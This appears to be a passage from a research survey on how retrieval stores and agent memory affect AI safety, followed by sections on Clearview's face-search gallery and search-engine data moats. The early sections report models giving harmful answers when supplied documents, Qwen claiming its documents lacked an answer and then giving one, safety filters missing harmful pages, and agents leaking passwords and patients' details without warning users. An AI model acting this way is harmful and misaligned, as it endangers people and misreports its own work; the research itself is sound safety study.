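These figures measure whether the answers were correct, not whether they were harmful. Three other models judged harm by majority vote and flagged fewer answers. They may have missed some harmful answers, such as those that gave the information but added that it was for educational purposes.

The judges' results had a similar pattern. Every model gave harmful answers most often when it had the article containing the answer, and least often when it had random articles. With on-topic articles, Gemma, Llama and Ministral gave about as many harmful answers as they did without documents, or fewer, while Phi gave slightly more and Qwen clearly more. Qwen refused outright when it was asked about a dangerous chemical and had no documents. When it had on-topic articles, it wrote that they didn't contain the answer,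 but then gave one anyway.

This experiment also suggests that a long input alone is not enough to make a model unsafe. The set with the answer did the most harm, although it contained only one article and most random and on-topic sets contained three.

The low scores with random articles are poor evidence of safety. The models had instructions to use only the documents, and many refused because the documents lacked the answer. Such refusals could disappear as soon as someone adds the right document to the store. Indira Saravanan and Fraser count them separately from refusals on the grounds that the request is dangerous. A safety test that counts both kinds as success would overstate how safe a growing store is.

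The results for on-topic documents are more consistent with Nawal and colleagues' than they first appear. Both studies tested Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-3-12B and Llama-3.1-8B, and both found that on-topic text without instructions for doing harm was a serious problem for Qwen but had little effect on the other two. In Nawal and colleagues' experiment, opposing pages raised Qwen's harm score from 1.97 to 2.90. Gemma's score hardly changed, and Llama's rise from 1.76 to 1.93 was not statistically reliable. Half of the eight models in Nawal and colleagues' average were from the Qwen family, which may make the problem look more general than it is.

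An and colleagues' results are harder to reconcile with these. Safe documents raised Llama-3-8B's rate from 0.3% to 7.9%, while on-topic articles had no such effect on the newer Llama-3.1-8B. One explanation is that the documents were safe in different senses. Indira Saravanan and Fraser excluded on-topic articles that answered even part of the question, whereas An and colleagues' safe documents included passages that a model could use harmfully. The studies also used different questions, search methods and judges.

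The choice of judge affects the figures too. In *RAG-Safety-Bench*, the three judges flagged 14%, 17% and 20% of the same answers as harmful, and often disagreed about which ones. All three ranked the conditions in broadly the same order, so comparisons between conditions are more reliable than any single percentage.

The experiments indicate that a document containing the answer has the largest and most consistent effect. Text on the same subject is enough to make some models less safe. Unrelated text does not increase harmful answers in these tests. Removing dangerous documents would therefore help a lot, but it would not make every model as safe as it is without a data store.

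Finding all the dangerous documents is also difficult. Nawal and colleagues ran a safety filter, Llama Guard 3, on their pages before giving them to any model. It flagged only 39.4% of the pages that actively supported the harmful request. When the filter was given both the page and the harmful request, it flagged 86.1% of the harmful pairs and none of 488 harmless pairs. When the same pages were paired with a neutral request to summarise them, it flagged only 35.0%. Filtering the model's answers worked better at stopping harm, but had a false-positive rate of 21 to 25%. After filtering, 5.1% of answers with a page were still harmful, compared with 3.6% without one.

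### Memory that fills during ordinary work

The experiments above all involve harmful requests, but a data store can also cause harm when every request is innocent. *Remembering More, Risking More* describes an assistant at a medical practice that saves notes about one patient's diabetes treatment and her family's heart disease. Months later, another patient with diabetes asks about medication. The assistant retrieves the first patient's notes and includes details from them in its reply.

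To find out whether such failures become more common as memory fills, the researchers first counted them over time. They ran an email assistant through 1,867 messages, dated January 2000 to August 2001, from one mailbox at Enron, the American energy company. The total number of unsafe replies rose steadily, but it also rose, more slowly, for an assistant without memory.

The company was heading for collapse during those months, so emails became more frequent and more sensitive, and both assistants had more chances to make a serious mistake. The trend was also a running total, which can never fall. The gap between the assistants suggested that memory did some harm, but the upward trend alone couldn't show that a fuller memory was more dangerous than an emptier one.

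The researchers therefore kept the test requests fixed and changed only the memory. They tested the agent after every 200 interactions. For each test, they reset the agent, replayed its work up to that point to fill the memory, and froze the memory as a read-only snapshot. They then ran the same 40 requests, called probes, and saved nothing from them. If the agent handled a probe safely after 200 interactions but unsafely after 2,000, the request could not be the reason.

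They also ran each probe on the same model with no memory, and an automated judge rated both answers. An unsafe answer counted against the memory only if the answer without memory was safe and the unsafe content matched a retrieved record. The memory-induced violation rate is the share of probes with such an answer:

q_a(ℓ) = (1/|T|) × Σ U_a(x, ℓ), summed over every probe x in T

Here a is the memory design, ℓ is the number of past interactions in memory, T is the set of probes, and |T| is its size. U_a(x, ℓ) is 1 if the answer to probe x counts against the memory and 0 otherwise.

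Suppose 12 of the 40 answers are unsafe with memory. Three of these come from probes that also produce unsafe answers without memory, and one more has no match in the retrieved records. Excluding these four leaves eight, so the rate is 8/40 = 0.20. Counting all 12 would give 0.30.

### Results by memory design

*Remembering More, Risking More* tested eight memory designs in three settings. Two were invented offices, a medical practice and a university registrar, each with about 4,000 computer-generated messages. The third used real Enron mailboxes.

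The rate usually rose as memory filled, but it depended heavily on the memory design. In the invented offices, designs that searched widely through old records reached about 0.3 to 0.5, while a design that kept only the most recent messages often stayed between 0.1 and 0.2, however long the agent had been working. On the Enron mailboxes, the rates were 0.05 to 0.15, or two to six of the 40 probes. Searching widely lets an agent reuse old lessons, but it can also retrieve a record about the wrong person or from the wrong year.

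Summaries can also lead an agent to state things that no source contains. In one case, the source emails mentioned severance payments of £15,000 for one employee and £25,000 for another, and the memory system summarised them as a range for European staff. When a third employee asked what to expect, the agent promised £20,000, a figure that appeared in neither email. The researchers found that designs whose searches often returned summaries tended to have higher rates. But a design that returned only original text also had one of the larger increases, so avoiding summaries would not be enough to prevent an increase. The effect of any one feature is hard to isolate because there were only eight designs, and they differed in several ways at once.

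To test whether the rise came from the order of the agent's messages, the researchers shuffled them, first in blocks of 50 and then individually. The upward trend mostly persisted in both cases, which suggests that the memory's contents matter more than their order. The exception was a design that arranges its records in a tree. Its rate dropped substantially when the messages were shuffled individually.

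### How far to trust the rates

The rates do not show how often these failures happen in real offices, because most of the probes came from a deliberately hard set. The researchers tried out ordinary, harmless requests, kept those on which at least one memory design had failed, and warn that results on this set are not estimates of prevalence. Choosing probes this way could also exaggerate the upward trend if the trial run used a fairly full memory. However, a random set of harmless requests showed the same upward trend at lower rates.

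The judge also flagged too many violations. People checked 855 pairs of answers, one written with memory and one without. The judge had attributed 161 violations to memory, and the people agreed with only 81 of them. They found none that the judge had missed, so the reported rates are upper bounds. False alarms were most common for the registrar, where only 29% of the violations the judge flagged were correct. If that share applied to a reported rate of 0.4, the true rate would be about 0.12.

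The researchers argue that these errors raise every point on the curve equally and so can't create a trend. This seems right for some errors, such as when the judge flagged routine office work. It is less certain for cases where the judge mistook a person's own records for someone else's, because a fuller memory holds more of each person's records and could produce more of these mistakes.

A second experiment used an automatic check instead of the judge. It ran on OpenClaw and SecLaw, two platforms on which an agent works inside a user's computer and keeps its memory in text files. The researchers replaced passwords and keys with unique strings, then automatically searched the agent's answers, files and logs for them. Each agent's memory contained a note describing a routine task, such as checking that a service was running, and following the note could expose a password. The researchers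 kept the note the same while adding up to 20,000 tokens of ordinary developer activity around it.

Agents exposed secrets more often as memory length increased in all seven combinations of model and platform. The increase was steepest for Claude Haiku 4.5 and smallest for Claude Opus 4.6. With the longest memory, GPT-5.4 exposed a secret in two of 20 tests (10%) on OpenClaw and six of 20 (30%) on SecLaw. None of the agents warned the user about the problem.

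The extra notes were harmful here, whereas random articles made models safer in *RAG-Safety-Bench*. Those articles replaced the dangerous information, while the developer notes surrounded it. The researchers suggest that access to passwords may have looked routine because many of the notes mentioned settings and services. They also suggest that safety instructions may have less influence as the input grows, but the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

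Because these office failures start with a retrieved record, a system can check for problems before the model writes anything. The researchers built a monitor that compares the people and details in a request with those in the retrieved records. It caught 97.0% of violations at the medical practice and 98.4% at the registrar. Judging from its overall scores, roughly half of its alarms were false at the practice, and a larger share were false at the registrar. False alarms may be tolerable if the system only drops the suspect record or answers without memory, but the system still loses some of the benefit of the store.

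### When the knowledge is missing from the weights

Some safety measures remove dangerous knowledge from a model instead of training the model to withhold it. O'Brien and colleagues did this by filtering hazardous biology text out of the training data. The filters took less than 1% of the computation used in training, and the filtered models did about as well as an unfiltered one on unrelated subjects. They also resisted learning the missing knowledge during up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of related text, more than ten times as much as models with earlier safeguards had withstood.

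But as the earlier test with abstracts showed, the filtered models could still use the removed knowledge when someone put it in their input. O'Brien and colleagues therefore also combined filtering with circuit breaking, a training method that disrupts a model's internal processing of chosen subjects. These models did poorly on the hazardous questions even with the passage in their input, but the protection failed when the researchers both supplied the passage and trained the models further on the removed subject. The models were small and the tests were multiple-choice questions about related but fairly harmless knowledge, so it is unclear how much a supplied passage would help with a real attempt to cause harm.

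These results limit what a developer can claim from evaluating a model alone. A developer might argue that a model is safe because it lacks some dangerous knowledge, and show that even determined retraining does not restore it. This is good evidence about the weights, but it supports a claim about a finished system only if the system has no way to obtain the knowledge. The system therefore can't have unrestricted web search or a store to which someone might add the relevant text. If anyone can download the weights, the developer can't guarantee these restrictions, because users can attach any store.

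If a developer argues instead that the model has the knowledge but refuses to share it, those refusals also need testing with documents. In An and colleagues' experiments, Llama-3-8B refused almost everything on its own but refused less when given documents. Neither argument covers the failures at the medical practice, because the private details were never in the weights and the patient's question gave the model no reason to refuse.

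O'Brien and colleagues suggest using this separation to improve safety. A company could keep hazardous knowledge out of a model's weights and put it in a database that only trusted users, such as approved researchers, can search. The model would then be useful to a vaccine laboratory with access but much less useful to anyone without it. Its safety would depend on who can search the database, which no test of the weights can check.

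## Observation of a deployed case: face search databases

A face search system identifies an unknown person by comparing their photo with a large collection of photos, called a gallery. These systems provide evidence from outside the laboratory because police forces already use them. The gallery is a data store, and what the system can do depends largely on it. With an empty gallery, the system can't identify anyone, so its no-store baseline is zero.

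### How a face search works

The software first finds and aligns the face in a photo, as Grother explains in *Face Recognition* (2026), a talk about his testing work at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). A neural network then turns the face into a vector, and the software scores how similar that vector is to the stored vector of every photo in the gallery. The search works much like the one in RAG, but no language model writes an answer afterwards.

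The operator can set the system to return only the candidates that score above a threshold, or a fixed number of candidates, say eight, however low they score. Clearview AI, a US company that sells face searches to police and other government agencies, uses a threshold. In Grother's illustration, a search with a threshold of 45 returns nothing. The user lowers the threshold to 42 and gets two leads, which a person then has to compare and investigate.

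According to Grother, a search with a recent leading algorithm will succeed if the person is in the gallery, the stored photo isn't too old, and the image is unaltered and reasonably clear (with some exceptions, such as twins). No algorithm can meet the first condition by itself. If c is the share of wanted people who are in the gallery, and m is the share of those people whom the system misses, the chance of finding a wanted person is

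c × (1 − m)

If the gallery covers 30% of wanted people (c) and the algorithm misses 1% of those it covers (m), the chance that a search finds a wanted person is 29.7%. A perfect algorithm would raise that chance only to 30%, while increasing the gallery's coverage to 60% would raise it to 59.4%.

If the person being searched for is not in the database, a system that always returns eight candidates will return eight wrong ones, and only the reviewer can prevent a mistake. CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* reports over a dozen wrongful arrests linked to the technology in recent years.

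Better algorithms improve searches of the same photos. Grother put a 2004 portrait of himself into a gallery with photos of 12 million other people. Algorithms from about 2023 could find it from a photo of him with his head turned 60 degrees. By 2026, algorithms could find it from a full profile.

### False matches in a growing gallery

Each comparison carries a small risk that two different people will look alike to the software. Let FMR be the false-match rate for one comparison and N the number of people in the gallery. The chance that a search for an absent person returns at least one false candidate is

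1 − (1 − FMR)^N

The average number of false candidates is N × FMR, so it grows in proportion to the gallery.

Suppose the threshold gives a false-match rate of one in 100 million. The second and third columns of the table show what happens as the gallery grows if the operator leaves the threshold alone, and the last two show what happens if the operator raises it to keep the average at 0.01 false candidates per search.

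| People in gallery | False candidates per search | Chance of at least one | False-match rate needed to stay at 0.01 | True matches missed at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.01 | 1.0% | 1 in 100 million | 0.8% |
| 10 million | 0.1 | 9.5% | 1 in 1 billion | 2.3% |
| 100 million | 1 | 63% | 1 in 10 billion | 5.1% |
| 1 billion | 10 | over 99.99% | 1 in 100 billion | 9.8% |

In this invented case, the last column assumes that scores for different people follow a bell curve with an average of 0, that scores for the same person follow one with an average of 8, and that both have a standard deviation of 1. Raising the threshold from 5.61 to 6.71 makes false matches a thousand times rarer, but it also rejects more true matches. The number of missed matches depends heavily on the algorithm. If scores for the same person averaged 10, the system would miss only about 0.05% of true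 matches even with a billion people.

Real systems can depart from the formula. Grother notes that with some algorithms the false-positive rate stays roughly constant as the gallery grows. NIST found in 2019 that the false-match rate was higher for women, for East Asians and Africans, and for the very young and the old, though this varied a lot between algorithms.

The make-up of the gallery therefore matters as well as its size. In an example from Grother, a gallery holds 20,000 people from one group, with a false-match rate of one in 100,000, and 80,000 from another, with a rate of one in 10 million. The example assumes that people from different groups never match each other. If police search for 1,000 people from each group who are not in the gallery, they should expect about 200 false positives for the first group and eight for the second. Adding more people from the first group would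 increase its false positives, even if the algorithm stayed the same.

### What the NIST tests measure

NIST runs the main public test of face search, the Face Recognition Technology Evaluation. Developers submit algorithms, which NIST runs on photos it keeps secret. The one-to-many part of the test measures how often a search misses someone who is in the gallery, and how often a search for someone who is absent returns a false candidate. A developer could lower either rate by letting the other rise, so NIST fixes the false-positive rate and ranks algorithms by their misses. Biometric Update's *NEC facial recognition takes top score in half of latest NIST 1:N* describes a comparison in which the false-positive rate was fixed at 0.003.

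The galleries are large by police standards. *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2*, by Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, reports that NIST's main set held 26.6 million photos of 12.3 million people in 2019. Some later tests used a gallery of 16 million. In August 2026 the vendor IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced that it had come first in most of the latest tests, including one with 12 million people.

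Published error rates for the best algorithms are very low. In early 2023, an earlier IDEMIA algorithm found the right person 99.88% of the time in the 12-million mugshot test, according to Biometric Update's *Facial recognition algorithms hit new accuracy highs in latest NIST test*. ID Tech's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024) reports that an algorithm from Japan's NEC missed the right person 0.15% of the time at a stricter false-positive rate of 0.001.

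These rates apply to good photos. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2020) warns that its low error rates came mostly from excellent mugshots of cooperative people, taken with an attendant present. Old photos are harder to match, especially if the person was young at the time. Grother reports that an algorithm Clearview submitted in 2024, tested on a gallery of 1.6 million border photos, missed 15.5% of women and 22.3% of men when ten years had passed since their early teens.

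NIST supplies both the gallery and the search photos, so its results for Clearview's algorithm apply to NIST's data store, not Clearview's. They don't measure how many people Clearview's gallery covers, how old its photos are, or how many link to the wrong name. In the formula above, NIST measures m but not c.

The false-positive rate doesn't apply to a much larger gallery either. A rate of 0.003 in a gallery of 12 million equals one false match in 4 billion comparisons. At the same threshold, a search of 60 billion images would return about 15 false candidates on average. This figure is rough because many images show the same person, web photos vary more than mugshots, and some algorithms compensate for gallery size. Still, a gallery 5,000 times larger than the one in the test needs to be tested separately.

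### The growth of Clearview's collection

Clearview gathers its images from social networks and other public web pages. Its collection held 3 billion images in March 2020, according to Fortune (2020), and the company announced 20 billion two years later (IAPP, *Clearview AI now features 20 billion facial images*, 2022). Its chief executive told Biometric Update that the collection had reached 50 billion by June 2024 (*Clearview facial recognition searches double, database reaches 50B images*). ID Tech's *U.S. Customs and Border Protection signs Clearview AI deal for tactical targeting* (2026) gives a figure of more than 60 billion for February 2026. The claimed total is now more than 70 billion, according to the company's profile in Biometric Update (*Clearview AI*).

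Those figures come from the company or repeat its claims, and regulators have not published independent counts over time. The Dutch data protection authority put the collection at more than 30 billion in September 2024, when Clearview was already claiming 50 billion. Techdirt's *Clearview Clears 30 Billion Scraped Images* objects that such numbers are hard to verify and that a larger collection isn't necessarily a better one.

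A collection of images can also grow without covering more people. Extra photos of someone already in the gallery may still help, because they make it more likely that one shows the person at a similar age and angle to the search photo. But there seems to be no public measurement of how Clearview's success rate changed as its database grew from 3 billion to 70 billion images.

Reports from users suggest wide coverage. By November 2023, 18 Ukrainian government agencies had used Clearview to identify more than 230,000 Russian soldiers, according to a Time article summarised in Biometric Update's *Clearview AI tops 40 billion reference images in facial recognition database*. Ukraine's own police photos presumably included few of these men. It is unclear how many identifications were correct.

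### Legal action against the collection

Data protection authorities have mostly objected to how Clearview built its gallery, regardless of how well its algorithm works. In May 2022, the UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) fined the company £7,552,800. Biometric Update's *UK ICO seeks to appeal data privacy decision on Clearview AI* reports that the ICO also ordered Clearview to stop collecting UK residents' data from the internet and to delete the data it already had. Italy's authority fined the company €20 million the same year. In September 2024, the Dutch authority fined it €30.5 million and threatened up to €5.1 million more if the violations continued.

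Clearview challenged the UK decision, and in 2023 a tribunal ruled that the ICO had no jurisdiction. The Upper Tribunal overturned most of that ruling in October 2025. According to DLA Piper's *ICO v Clearview* (2025), the Upper Tribunal held that a private company doesn't gain immunity by selling services to foreign governments. It also held that monitoring people's behaviour includes "passive collection, sorting, classification and automated data storing" when the purpose is later profiling, even if another organisation does the profiling. On this reading, Clearview was monitoring people by creating and maintaining the gallery, even before any customer ran a search.

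The Upper Tribunal decided only that the law applied. It sent the rest of Clearview's challenge back to a new lower tribunal, according to Faegre Drinker's *Decision of the UK Information Commissioner's Office Tribunal on Clearview AI* (2025). Clearview then took the jurisdiction question to the Court of Appeal, which heard it from 19 to 21 October 2026. The court must decide whether Clearview itself monitors behaviour, whether its work relates to monitoring by its customers, and whether serving foreign states takes that work outside UK law, as Rijo sets out in *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine* (2026). No judgment had appeared by early December.

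Burt (2026) reports in *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring* that Clearview told the court a deletion order could end its business. The claim is plausible because a photo from the web often doesn't show where the person lives. To remove UK residents, the company might have to work out who they are or delete far more than the order requires.

In the United States, people whose photos Clearview had collected sued under privacy laws. A proposed settlement would have given them a 23% stake in the company. A federal appeals court threw out the settlement in 2026, as Bilyk reports in *Clearview biometrics settlement tossed; Lawyers didn’t represent everyone involved, judges say* (2026). The court objected to how the deal treated different groups of plaintiffs, so its ruling doesn't decide whether Clearview may keep the photos.

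The European orders have had little visible effect. Clearview has no office in the EU and denies that EU law applies to it, which makes fines hard to collect. In October 2025 the Austrian privacy group noyb filed a criminal complaint against the company and its managers, arguing that it had ignored the regulators. Vlačihová, in *60 miliard tváří*, considers the case a test of whether Europe can enforce its data protection law, and thinks it is going badly so far. The collection Clearview claims to hold has more than tripled since the UK order of 2022, though the total can't show whether the company removed any one country's residents.

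### How language models differ

A face search needs at least one photo of a person to find her. If Clearview deletes every photo of her, its system can no longer find her, although it may still return someone who looks like her. Deleting a document from a language model's data store removes information less reliably, because the model's weights may also contain it, as they did for some of Lewis and colleagues' questions.

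Face search also benefits from added data differently than systems that draw on text. Each new person in a gallery is one more person the system can find, so coverage can keep rising until the gallery includes nearly everyone. Text is much more repetitive, and one passage can help with many questions, which may help explain the early plateau that Singh and colleagues found.

An auditor with access to a gallery could count the people in it and estimate whom the system can identify, but no similar count would show what a language model could work out by combining documents. Face search is therefore an unusually clear example of how testing a model can miss what the data adds, because an algorithm would get the same NIST score whether its owner held a thousand photos or 70 billion.

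## Market studies of whether accumulated data protects a lead

Clearview collected its photos from public web pages, so a rival with enough time and money could build a similar gallery. A search engine's records of what users click are much harder to copy because nobody else has them. A firm has a data moat if exclusive data like this gives it a lasting advantage. Economists have studied data moats closely in web search, where they can measure how much past searches improve new results and whether better results attract users.

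### Three conditions for a data moat

A firm has a data moat only if all of these conditions hold:

1. The data improves the product.
2. Rivals can't obtain the data or replace it with something that works as well.
3. The improvement has not saturated, so the leader's extra data still makes its product noticeably better than a rival's.

Data is unlikely to protect a firm's lead if it doesn't improve the product or if competitors can buy it. If more data eventually stops improving the product, the leader's advantage also depends on how much data its rival has. Suppose a service stops improving at 10 million records. A leader with 500 million then has no data advantage over a rival with 20 million, but it may have a large one over a newcomer with 100,000.

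Accumulated data can also protect a product's lead for only some requests. In the retrieval experiments, larger stores helped most with obscure facts, and web search shows a similar pattern.

### The loop from users to data to quality

The usual argument for data moats is that a firm with more users collects more data, uses the data to improve its product, and so attracts more users. *Data-enabled learning, network effects, and competitive advantage* (Hagiu and Wright, 2023) presents a mathematical model of firms that compete in this way, and distinguishes across-user learning from within-user learning. In across-user learning, a firm pools data from many customers, as when a map service detects traffic jams from everyone's phones. In within-user learning, a firm learns from one customer's repeated use, as when a music service learns a listener's taste, and that listener would have to start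 again with a competitor.

Economists had long studied firms whose costs fall with practice, such as aircraft factories. In an earlier version of their model, also called *Data-enabled learning, network effects and competitive advantage*, Hagiu and Wright (2020) list three ways that learning from data differs from this. It raises what customers will pay instead of lowering costs, it can tailor the product to each customer, and it can improve the product while people are still using it.

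In the model, a firm's advantage depends on the shape of the firms' learning curves, any difference between them, how much data each firm has accumulated, and what customers believe. The loop between users and data therefore doesn't guarantee a lasting lead. Suppose, for illustration, that a firm gains 10% more users, and that every 10% increase in data eventually brings in 2% more users. That 2% then brings in another 0.4%, which brings in 0.08%, and so on, until the total gain levels off at 12.5%. If a 10% increase in data brought in 10% more users instead, the lead would keep growing until something else stopped it.

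Hagiu and Wright think weak loops are the usual case. In *When Data Creates Competitive Advantage*, an article for managers, they argue that people tend to greatly overestimate the advantage data gives. In a policy article, *Data-enabled learning* (2021), they add that data usually locks customers in less than an ordinary network effect does. A telephone network becomes more useful as soon as another person joins, but another customer's data is useful only if the firm can learn something new from it.

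Jens Prüfer and Christoph Schottmüller used a different model and reached a more pessimistic conclusion. In their model, user data makes innovation cheaper, so if a small firm launches a better product, the leader can copy it quickly and at lower cost. Investors expect this and don't fund the small firm, so the leader has little reason to innovate either. *How Important Are User-Generated Data for Search Result Quality?* (Klein, Kurmangaliyeva and colleagues, 2025), which Prüfer co-wrote, summarises the model.

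In the 1990s the leading search engine was Yahoo, which sorted websites by hand. Google, then a newcomer, ranked pages by the links between them and used no data about users. It began learning from its users' clicks in 2001, and Klein and colleagues credit that change with making it the market leader by 2003. They argue that Google could catch up with Yahoo because search did not yet depend on click data, so its rise is not evidence against data moats.

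### An experiment with a small search engine

Klein and colleagues wanted to know whether Google gives better results because of its algorithm or its data. They worked with Cliqz, a small search engine in Munich, which kept its algorithm and index of web pages fixed and varied only its records of past clicks. The experiments that enlarged a language model's data store without changing its weights used the same design.

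Cliqz ranked one week of German users' searches from April 2020 by popularity and divided them into five groups.

| Queries, from most to least popular | Average searches per week | Share of all searches |
|---|---|---|
| Top 0.2% | 72.1 | 11% |
| Next 0.8% | 9.8 | 6% |
| Next 4% | 3.2 | 10% |
| Next 20% | 1.2 | 18% |
| Last 75% | 1.0 | 56% |

The researchers drew 1,000 queries from each group, and Cliqz answered each query 12 times, using a different amount of its click data each time, from 0.1% to all of it. For about 500 of the queries, people then rated the top five results on a seven-point scale without knowing which search engine had produced them. They also rated results from Google and Bing.

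For the three more popular query groups, the quality of Cliqz's results stopped improving at about 20% of its data, and its results were about as good as Google's. For the two rarer groups, Cliqz's quality was much lower and was still rising when it used all its data. Google's results were only slightly worse for rare queries than for common ones. Since the two rarer groups make up 74% of searches, they account for most of the overall difference in quality between the search engines.

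The experiment is good evidence that click data improves a small search engine's results and that Cliqz did not have enough of it. Klein and colleagues acknowledge that it can't show whether Cliqz would have matched Google with Google's data.

The researchers consider their estimates conservative, because a search engine with less data would also have a worse-trained algorithm. But their way of removing data could exaggerate the effect for rare queries, because they multiplied each click count by the share of data kept and rounded down. When Cliqz used half its data, a page with ten clicks for a query kept five, but a page with one click kept none. Deleting half the clicks at random would have kept about half of those single clicks.

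### Longer histories and more users

A search engine can gain data by serving more people or by keeping old records longer. Chiou and Tucker (2017), in *Search Engines and Data Retention*, studied the value of keeping records. Under pressure from European regulators, Yahoo cut its retention period from 13 months to 3 in December 2008, and Bing cut its own from 18 months to 6 in January 2010. If the shorter retention made results worse, more people should have searched again, on the same engine or another. Chiou and Tucker compared how often UK users did so before and after each change, using the other search engines as a control group.

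Chiou and Tucker found no measurable effect. In the two months around Bing's change, the average search site's share of the visits that followed a Bing search fell by 0.05 percentage points. The standard error implies a 95% interval from a fall of 0.13 points to a rise of 0.03, which is small compared with the average share of 0.85%. The Yahoo result is much less precise, with an interval from a fall of 0.25 points to a rise of 0.22, so repeat searches could have increased by about a quarter without the study detecting it. They again found no effect when Yahoo lengthened its retention period to 18 months in 2011.

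These results conflict less with the Cliqz experiment than they seem to. The policies mostly made old records anonymous; Bing, for example, deleted the IP addresses attached to old searches. A search engine can do that and still keep counts of how many people clicked each page for each query, which is the information Cliqz removed. Chiou and Tucker also couldn't separate rare queries from common ones, so they could have missed a decline limited to rare queries.

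Schäfer and Sapi (2023), in *Complementarities in learning from data*, studied individual search terms using about 80 million Yahoo searches made by 29 million users over 32 days in the summer of 2010. They counted a result as good if the user's last click was on the top link, since a user who came back and picked another link was probably not satisfied. Results for a search term improved as more people searched for it, and improved faster when Yahoo had longer histories for those people.

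One possible reason is that a click is more informative when the search engine has data about the person who made it. If people who often read about cars click one page for "jaguar" and people who read about wildlife click another, the search engine can learn to show each group a different page. Without their histories, it can't tell the two groups' clicks apart. A large firm may therefore benefit both from having more users and from having more data about each of them, and a study that measures only one of these can underestimate its advantage.

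In *The Impact of Big Data on Firm Performance*, Bajari, Chernozhukov and colleagues (2019) studied Amazon's sales forecasts. Forecasts for a product became more accurate as its sales history grew, although each extra period helped less. Adding more products from the same category made no noticeable difference, so a retailer with more products doesn't automatically get better forecasts for each one.

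All of these studies are compatible with diminishing returns. Another click on a common query or another week of sales data for an old product adds almost nothing. But many searches are rare. Chiou and Tucker cite a 2008 Google figure that 20% of each day's searches had not appeared in the previous 90 days. A large search engine can therefore stay ahead because it has seen many more rare queries, even if it gains little from more data on any one query.

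### Whether better results win users

For accumulated data to protect a lead, users must also respond to quality. *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (Allcott, Castillo and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 2,354 people who searched on desktop computers in the United States. Before the experiment, 96% of them used Google for most of their searches. For more than two months, a browser extension recorded which search engine they used.

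When the researchers asked Google users to choose a search engine, only 1.2% switched to Bing. They offered others $10 to use Bing for two weeks, and 58% accepted. After the two weeks, with no further payment, 33% of those who had switched chose to stay with Bing. Many said it was better than they had expected. The researchers offered a third group $10 to change their default to Bing for two days. Two months later, those who had accepted still made 46% of their searches on Bing. Among the people who kept using it, 38% said they preferred it, while 42% said they had forgotten to switch back or hadn't bothered.

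The researchers also made Bing worse for some participants by reversing the order of its results. Those participants rated Bing lower, but its market share fell by only 3.4 percentage points, a drop that was not statistically significant. The true effect could be as large as 9 points.

To measure what data adds, Allcott and colleagues used Bing's internal records for 43,991 queries that were new in January 2022. They followed each query for a year and fitted this formula:

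r(n) = α + β × (n^(1−θ) − 1) / (1 − θ)

Here n is the number of earlier searches for the query, and r is the share of searches in which the user clicks the top result. The fitted values are α = 0.1811, the starting rate; β = 0.0056, which sets the size of the gain from data; and θ = 0.9458, which sets how quickly that gain shrinks. If θ were 1, the curve would be logarithmic, so every doubling of the data would add the same amount to r.

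According to the formula, going from 1 search to 10 raises the click rate by about 1.4 percentage points, and going from 1,000 to 10,000 raises it by about 2.0. The second increase takes 9,000 extra searches rather than 9, so each extra search raises the click rate nearly 700 times as much in the lower range. Allcott and colleagues estimate that access to Google's data would raise Bing's average click rate from 23.5% to 24.8%.

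They then combined this estimate with their experimental results to predict how several policies would affect Google's share of US desktop search. Consumer benefit is the estimated value to users, in dollars per person per year.

| Scenario | Google's share | Consumer benefit |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 88.9% | $0 |
| Google shares its data | 88.9% | +$0.01 |
| Chrome users must choose a search engine | 87.6% | +$0.07 |
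| Bing is the default in every browser | 50.0% | −$72.91 |
| Bing is the default at first, then users choose | 74.2% | +$0.06 |
| Users know both engines' quality and switch freely | 75.7% | +$5.92 |
| The same, and Google shares its data | 75.6% | +$5.94 |

Sharing data has almost no effect in these predictions, even when users are fully informed. The loop from users to data to quality makes the policies' effects on market share only about 1% larger, compared with 25% in the invented example above. On these estimates, Google keeps its lead mainly because many people prefer it and most of the others never try anything else. Google also pays $26 billion a year to be the default search engine on browsers and phones.

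The calculations about data are the most speculative part of the study, as Allcott and colleagues say themselves. They extend results for new queries to all queries, and they depend on the imprecise estimate of how users respond to quality. When the researchers assumed the strongest response their data allowed, sharing mattered more but still much less than users' habits and beliefs. Microsoft, which owns Bing, supplied the search records, and three of the five researchers had previously worked at Microsoft Research. Another had been a consultant to Google in litigation. (Tucker has also received Google funding for other research.)

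Allcott and colleagues studied Bing, while Klein and colleagues studied Cliqz, a very different rival to Google. Bing already had 11% of the market in Allcott and colleagues' model, so it had handled many rare queries, whereas Cliqz had handled few. Google's data could therefore help a newcomer a lot even if it helped Bing little. A newcomer would also have more trouble than Bing getting people to try it.

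Microsoft added ChatGPT to Bing in February 2023, but global market shares hardly moved over the next year and a half. The two groups suggest different explanations. Klein and colleagues offer this as a sign that a better algorithm can't make up for Google's data. The other possible explanation is that most Google users never try Bing, so they wouldn't notice an improvement in it, whether it came from data or from a better model.

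### Forcing a leader to share

Courts and regulators have begun to make Google share data. In August 2024, a US federal judge ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search. In September 2025, he ordered it to give qualified competitors parts of its search index and some of its data on how people use the results. Google appealed in January 2026.

The European Union's Digital Markets Act, which has applied to the largest platforms since March 2024, gives rival search engines the right to request from Google data on users' searches. In January 2026, the European Commission opened proceedings to specify how Google must comply, including whether AI chatbot providers can also claim the data.

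These measures could test whether accumulated data protects Google's lead. If a lack of click data holds rivals back, their results should improve mainly on rare queries, and the smallest search engines should gain the most. If rivals' results improve but their market shares don't grow, that would support Allcott and colleagues' view that data is not the main obstacle.

Accumulated data could affect chatbots differently from search engines. When a chatbot searches the web before answering, the search index serves as its data store, so a better index could improve its answers directly. A chatbot that already has many users also doesn't have Bing's problem of getting people to try it. The Cliqz and Bing studies examined only ordinary search results, so they are only indirect evidence about AI products.

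Klein and colleagues support mandatory sharing of search data. They describe it as necessary for competition in search but probably not enough. Google collects the data as a by-product of running its search engine and can still use it after a rival receives a copy. Hagiu and Wright warn in their policy article that forced sharing may leave customers worse off overall, for example because a firm that must hand over what it learns from users has less reason to offer them a good deal.

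### When the AI provider learns from its clients

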